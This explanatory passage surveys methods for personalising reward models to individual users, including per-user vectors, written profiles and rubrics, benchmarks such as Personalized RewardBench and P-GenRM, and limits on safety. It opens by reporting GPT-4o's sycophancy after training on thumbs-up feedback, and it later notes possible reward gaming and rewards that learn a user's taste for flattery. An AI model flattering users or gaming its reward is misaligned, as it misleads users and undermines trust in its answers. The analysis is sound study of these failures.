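The failure to catch the problem before release is better documented. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that had just been made a reward, so any flattery that earned a thumbs-up would look like an improvement in both training and testing.

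Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the model anyway because the numbers were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

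## Fitting the reward to an individual user

An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who asked the question. This causes little trouble when people want the same things, but when their preferences differ, those in the minority can get the wrong kind of answer every time.

### What a pooled reward loses

Suppose 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on their pooled comparisons fits the overall 60% win rate for short answers, so it scores them higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A policy that maximises this reward gives everyone short answers. The gap reflects how many people prefer short answers, not how much the choice matters to each person.

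A penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. If the starting policy writes short and long answers equally often and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, the best policy writes short answers 98% of the time. With a strength of 1, it writes them 60% of the time, regardless of which length the user prefers. Users get the length they prefer only 52% of the time, less often than if everyone got short answers.

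Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses the same split, with 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring nuanced caveats. Gârbacea adds that a person can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If 60% of users are in the majority on each and the three preferences are independent, only about 22% are in the majority on all three.

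With more than two options, a reward model trained on many users' pooled preferences doesn't always favour the one most people like best. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) cites a result that standard training on human feedback combines preferences like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Suppose 60% of people like short answers best, then medium, then long, while 40% like medium best, then long, then short. If the data contain every pair equally often, short answers win 60% of their comparisons and medium answers win 70%, so the reward model favours medium answers even though most people like short ones best.

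Users disagree much more in some datasets than in others. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines the five people who made the most comparisons in OpenAI's Reddit summarisation data. At least one of them disagreed with the others on 49% of pairs, but a majority vote still matched each person's choices 81% to 87% of the time. In another dataset, eight reward models simulated users, and the majority vote matched one of them only 33% of the time. Personalising the reward could help that simulated user far more than any of the five people.

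### Four ways to represent a user

One option is to learn a vector, a short list of numbers, for each user. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which each type of user puts different weights on the same features of an answer:

r_i(x, y) = θ_i · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) lists the features of answer y to prompt x, and θ_i holds the weights of user type i. Suppose the features are brevity and warmth. One user has weights of 2 and 0.5, and another has −1 and 0.5. A short, cool answer with features (1, 0) scores 2 for the first user and −1 for the second, while a long, warm one with features (0, 1) scores 0.5 for both. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first user has an 82% chance of choosing the short answer, and the second has an 82% chance of choosing the long one.

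A model can learn the features that describe a user's preferences without anyone naming them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduces a method called VPL, in which one network takes several of a user's past comparisons and estimates a vector representing that user's preferences, along with how uncertain the estimate is. The reward model then uses the vector to score an answer. The drawback is that neither the user nor the developer can tell what the numbers in the vector mean.

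Fitting a reward to each user takes less data per person if users are modeled as mixtures of common types. The PAL method learns a small set of typical preferences from everyone's comparisons and represents each user as a blend of them, for example 70% "brief and formal" and 30% "detailed and friendly". For a new user, it only has to estimate the proportions from their past choices. But a blend of common types may be a poor fit for someone with unusual tastes.

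A written profile is easier to inspect. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), a language model guesses the reasons for a user's past choices and writes a description of the user. The grader reads this description and a few informative past choices before it compares new answers. The grader must still infer what the description implies for each answer.

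A personal rubric lists what a particular user wants from a response. For a user who wants short answers, it might require the conclusion in the first sentence and no background unless the user asks for it. The user can also correct a wrong criterion.

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, including several based on vectors, and found gaps of up to 36% between them when users strongly disagreed. The most accurate method was a shared reward model with a learned vector for each user, trained to predict both individual choices and general preferences. It did up to 6% better than a separate reward model for each user, presumably because it could also learn from other people's comparisons.

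### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models pick the answer that suits a particular user. Its questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset of real questions from the Stack Exchange websites. Each example includes the user's earlier questions, the user's description of what they need, and about five personal criteria (*Pathways of Thoughts*, 2025). A language model extracted the criteria from the description, and people checked them.

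For each of 2,830 questions, Google's Gemini-3-Flash was given the personal criteria and wrote two answers, a preferred one meant to meet them and a rejected one meant to avoid them. Five annotators then rated the answers from 1 to 5, and Gemini rewrote any they found unsatisfactory. Across the three subject areas, the preferred answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for meeting the criteria, and the rejected answers 1.44 to 1.49.

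The researchers wanted the two answers to be equally good in every other way, but the preferred answers scored 0.40 to 0.67 points higher for helpfulness and also did better on accuracy and relevance. A reward model with no information about the user could therefore identify some of them by their general quality.

The table shows how often selected models chose the preferred answer. None of them saw the user's history except in the last row, where Gemini received both the history and the true criteria:

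| Grader | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2-7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash with the true criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The leading models scored about 70% to 75%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal criteria overlap with common sense. For example, one user wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, and the rejected answer discussed technical matters instead.

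Style may explain a little of the result. A simple classifier using only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. But when another model paraphrased all the answers, the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 points, so the models were probably responding mostly to content.

#### Is the hard part learning the criteria or grading?

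The jump to 98% suggests that learning what a user wants is harder than judging whether an answer provides it. The benchmark is stronger evidence that learning a user's wants is hard than that judging an answer against them is easy.

Knowing the criteria clearly matters, but current methods infer little about them from a user's history. Adding the raw history made general reward models less accurate. Having a separate model first predict the criteria from the history usually restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without a history, but it remained far below 98%. Ma and colleagues also trained personalised reward models with 8 billion parameters. Giving these models the history helped in 12 of 15 comparisons, by at most 7.4 points.

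The user's history may lack the necessary information. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) notes that LaMP-QA's criteria come from the description of the current question. They therefore reflect what the user needs this time as well as any lasting taste. If someone asks how to lose weight and their description mentions a knee injury, ten earlier questions about films won't reveal it. In such cases, asking the user would probably work better than a more powerful method of reading the history.

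The evidence that grading is easy is much weaker, because Gemini wrote the answers to meet or avoid the same criteria it later used to judge them. Answers seldom differ so clearly in training. A policy's answers to one prompt may each meet three of five criteria, and the grader then has to judge every criterion correctly to rank them.

A grader can rank answers correctly and still score the bad ones far too high. In the researchers' own check, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen grader given the true criteria agreed with people about which answer was better on 97.5% of pairs. But on a scale from 0 to 1, it gave the rejected answers an average of 0.39, while people gave them 0.12.

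#### Does a better score produce a better policy?

Ma and colleagues also used six of the reward models to train a Qwen policy with half a billion parameters, and the Qwen grader scored the policy's answers against the users' criteria. The rank correlation between accuracy on their benchmark and these scores was only 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match, although they call that accuracy a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

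With only six models, even that figure is very uncertain. The least accurate of the six, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best policy, while a larger InternLM2 model produced one that scored below the untrained policy. The benchmark did predict results better than two earlier ones, whose correlations were 0.03 and 0.14.

### Training a policy on each user's criteria

The most direct test of personal rubrics as a training reward also uses this dataset. In *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context*, Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani (2026) trained three small policies with GRPO. Each policy could search a user's earlier questions before answering, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model graded the answer from 0 to 2 on each of the user's criteria. The reward was the average of these grades, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

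When a user asked how many papers a postdoc should expect to publish, the policy searched the user's history for their field and institution. It found earlier questions about jobs for mathematicians and answered for mathematics. The policy never saw the criteria, so it had to learn what to look for.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy scored 0.526, compared with 0.469 for the best competing method and 0.378 without personalisation. Across the three policies, the relative gains over the best competitor ranged from 8.8% to 12.0%. But the same grader and the same kind of criteria were used for both the reward and the test score, so some of the gains may come from gaming. Also, no users said whether they preferred the new answers.

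Amirizaniani and colleagues also tried to discourage pointless use of personal details by subtracting from each advantage the score of an answer written without the user's history. Removing this step lowered the 7-billion-parameter policy's score to 0.474. It is unclear exactly why the step helps, because it subtracts the same amount from every answer to a prompt and so can't change their order.

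### Inferring criteria from past choices

Most users don't write down what they need, so a system usually has to infer criteria from their behaviour. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a generative reward model from Alibaba. The model takes as input three of a user's past choices between answers and any preferences the user has stated. It then describes the user, writes weighted criteria for the current question and scores the new answers.

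Training had three stages. The model first imitated example assessments by OpenAI's o3. In reinforcement learning, it then received a reward of 1 for scoring the user's preferred answer higher and up to 0.5 for inferring criteria that covered the user's stated or likely preferences. The last stage used increasingly difficult pairs of answers.

P-GenRM can also use the histories of similar users. It groups the written profiles into 50 clusters and finds the users closest to the current one. It scores the answers several times using the current user's history and several times using similar users' histories, then adds the two averages.

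Zhang and colleagues tested the system on choices by real people: 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and 720 participants in PRISM, a study of preferences that focuses on values and controversial topics. All the methods in this table used models with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Grader with no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
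| Grader with past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Grader with a SynthesizeMe profile | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Vector per user (VPL) | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Mixture of user types (PAL) | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 own scores and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 16 own scores and 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| P-GenRM, 8 scores from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

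The pooled reward model beat both VPL and PAL by at least 5 points on each dataset. A personalised method can therefore do worse than one that ignores the user, if what it learns about each person doesn't make up for what it fails to learn from everyone else.

Scores from similar users helped only when added to the user's own. Alone, they were much less accurate than the user's own scores, and using 16 similar users instead of 8 erased the gain, perhaps because the additional people were less similar to the user. The full system's lead over plain P-GenRM is fairly uncertain on Chatbot Arena, where each figure has a standard error of almost 2 points. Its 2.7-point lead on PRISM is more certain.

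Zhang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with P-GenRM as the reward model. They gave the policy the same kind of history as the reward model. Three language models, not the users, rated how well its answers suited each user on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.95 to 3.35 after training with GRPO, compared with 3.16 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without this training.

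### Learning criteria from what people write

In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) infer a user's standards from the user's own writing. They used Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines by real authors. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reads some of an author's texts and proposes criteria for the author's style. The system then keeps only the criteria that enough of those texts meet. In the strictest setting, all of the texts must meet a criterion for it to be kept.

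This filter alone isn't enough, because a criterion such as "uses clear language" fits almost anyone. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded the model only for writing rubrics that the author's texts would satisfy, the real Amazon reviews and nearly all the AI imitations got full marks. They therefore rewarded the model for scoring the author's next text higher than several imitations of it. One version of this reward also depended on the real text's score.

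The test counts the share of texts that meet every criterion in the author's rubric. This table shows how far the real texts were ahead of the best imitations, in percentage points, and how many authors got a usable rubric:

| Rubric writer | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Authors with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 | 49–75% |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | +0.7 | +0.4 | −2.2 | 82–87% |
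| Qwen3-8B, trained on the lead and the real text's score | +2.6 | +7.8 | +1.8 | 99–100% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the lead only | +0.3 | +3.6 | +5.4 | 99–100% |

Training produced rubrics for nearly every user, but real texts scored only slightly higher than the best imitations. On Amazon reviews, real texts met every criterion 93.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best imitations. The rubrics separated authors from generic AI text much more clearly, as reviews generated without any user history met every criterion only 27.2% of the time.

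Qiu and colleagues trained the rubric writer but no policy that answers users, so it is unknown whether their rubrics would work as a reward. They might not, because the way people write isn't necessarily the way they want an assistant to write. Someone who posts hasty, misspelled reviews may want help writing a polished one.

### Shared and personal rules for an assistant's memory

An assistant that talks to someone for months has to decide what to remember. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy to do this with simulated users. The policy reads a long conversation in pieces and rewrites a short summary after each. It then uses the final summary to answer a question about the user, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong.

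That reward doesn't show which updates to the summary were useful. The system therefore compares successful and failed attempts and writes two sets of criteria, one for mistakes common to many users and one for mistakes specific to one user. For a simulated user called Malia, whose tastes change often, preferences older than two conversations count as out of date under the personal criteria.

The rubric affects credit only when the final answer is right. A frozen copy of the model then computes the probability of the updates with the rubric in its context, and the parts it gives a higher probability than the policy did get extra credit. When the answer is wrong, the system uses ordinary GRPO. A bad criterion can therefore give some credit to the wrong parts, but it can't make a failed attempt count as successful.

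On PersonaMem, a test with 20 simulated people, the policy answered 76.8% of questions correctly, compared with 67.5% for the best competing method. Removing the shared criteria lowered accuracy more (to 66.5%) than removing the personal ones did (to 70.3%).

The personal criteria didn't help everyone. Han and colleagues divided the 20 simulated people into four groups by how often their preferences changed and how often they used the assistant. Personal criteria lowered accuracy by 4.4 points for frequent users whose preferences changed often. The researchers suggest that these preferences changed faster than the system could gather reliable evidence about them. With only about five people per group, the loss could also be due to chance.

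These projects tested different parts of the problem:

| Work | Users | Training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Real questions and needs, with answers by Gemini | Mainly ranked pairs, but also trained a very small policy |
| Amirizaniani and colleagues | Real questions and needs | Trained three policies, scored by the grader used in training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real choices by 851 people | Ranked pairs and trained one policy, scored by language models |
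| Qiu and colleagues | Real authors' texts | Trained a rubric writer but no answering policy |
| Han and colleagues | Simulated people | Trained a memory policy, scored on correct answers |

None of them asked the original users whether the trained policy suited them better.

### Objections and replies

One objection to personal rewards is that three choices are very little evidence. A user with no preference about length has a 25% chance of choosing the longer response all three times or the shorter one all three times, and the system may then write a criterion about length. People are also inconsistent. Dong and colleagues think human consistency in these comparisons is unlikely to exceed 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

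Zhang and colleagues found that P-GenRM's accuracy rose from 59.8% with one of a user's past choices to 72.7% with three, while a fourth made no clear difference. This is encouraging for users with some history but not for new ones. A sensible default is to start with shared criteria and add personal ones only when there is good evidence for them. Han and colleagues' system does this by leaving the personal rubric empty if the shared one already covers most of a user's problems. Removing that rule lowered accuracy on PersonaMem from 76.8% to 59.6%.

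Old evidence of a user's preferences can mislead even when there is plenty of it. P-GenRM generates new criteria for every question, so it can adapt to someone who wants facts about music but a discussion about morality. But it samples past choices at random, so a choice from last year can count as much as one from yesterday. Qiu and colleagues assume that preferences don't change. Favouring recent choices would help, but the loss Han and colleagues found among frequent users suggests this may not be enough for people whose tastes change quickly.

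People's stated preferences can also differ from their choices. On a sample of the PRISM data, o3 predicted users' choices correctly 62.4% of the time without user information. An inferred profile raised this to 64.0%, and the user's stated style preferences raised it to 64.2%. Combining both with the user's own ratings of what matters gave 66.2%, so inferred and stated evidence seem to complement each other.

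The result doesn't show whether to follow users' stated preferences or their choices when the two conflict. Someone may ask for blunt criticism and then choose the kinder answer every time. Unlike a vector, a written rubric at least lets the system show the user the conflict and ask which to follow.

Flattery is a harder problem, because a reward that perfectly predicts one person's choices will also learn any weakness that person has for praise. OpenAI suspected that user ratings had amplified GPT-4o's flattery, even though those ratings came from many people, some of whom presumably disliked it. A reward fitted to one user has no ratings from other people to offset that user's taste for flattery.

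Developers can base personal criteria on what users need rather than on what they approve of, as LaMP-QA does with its written descriptions. Developers can also ban suspect criteria. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which builds personal rubrics for role-playing conversations, doesn't allow response length as a proxy for a good experience. A similar ban on rewarding agreement or praise would be easy to add, though a policy could still learn subtler ways to please users.

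Privacy is another concern because all these methods need a record of what someone has asked or chosen. P-GenRM also uses other people's histories to score an answer. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) derives each user's vector from data that stays with that user. This reduces the need for a central store of conversations, but the vector still contains information about the person. A written rubric reveals more if stolen, but it is the only one of these records that users can easily read and correct.

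#### Criteria that no user should override

Gârbacea answers the safety objections with "bounded personalization", which adapts to the user within safety limits that apply to everyone. Such limits are needed, since Dong and colleagues found that personalising a reward model could lower its results on standard safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

For one user, P-GenRM inferred a rubric that gave safety 5 points out of 100 because the user "hasn't highlighted safety concerns". An unsafe answer that did everything else well could score 95. Most people never mention safety because they take it for granted, so a user's silence about it shouldn't lower its weight.

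Learning the limits from users' choices is risky too. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), which studies sequences of actions rather than text, finds that a pooled reward model can learn a safety preference that everyone shares. But the model also learns the majority's other preferences, and the results depend heavily on how much weight the developer gives the model. Written criteria avoid both problems if an answer that fails any of them gets no reward, however well it suits the user.

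Deciding what belongs behind the gate is the difficult part. The user can usually decide length, tone, order and the amount of jargon, but not factual accuracy, warnings about serious harm or the safety of other people. Some preferences fall on both sides, including the one in Gârbacea's example, where a user prefers direct answers to caveats. That user can reasonably get fewer caveats in a film recommendation. But the bleeding warning in the answer about warfarin and ibuprofen is also a caveat, and the user's preference should at most shorten it to one sentence.
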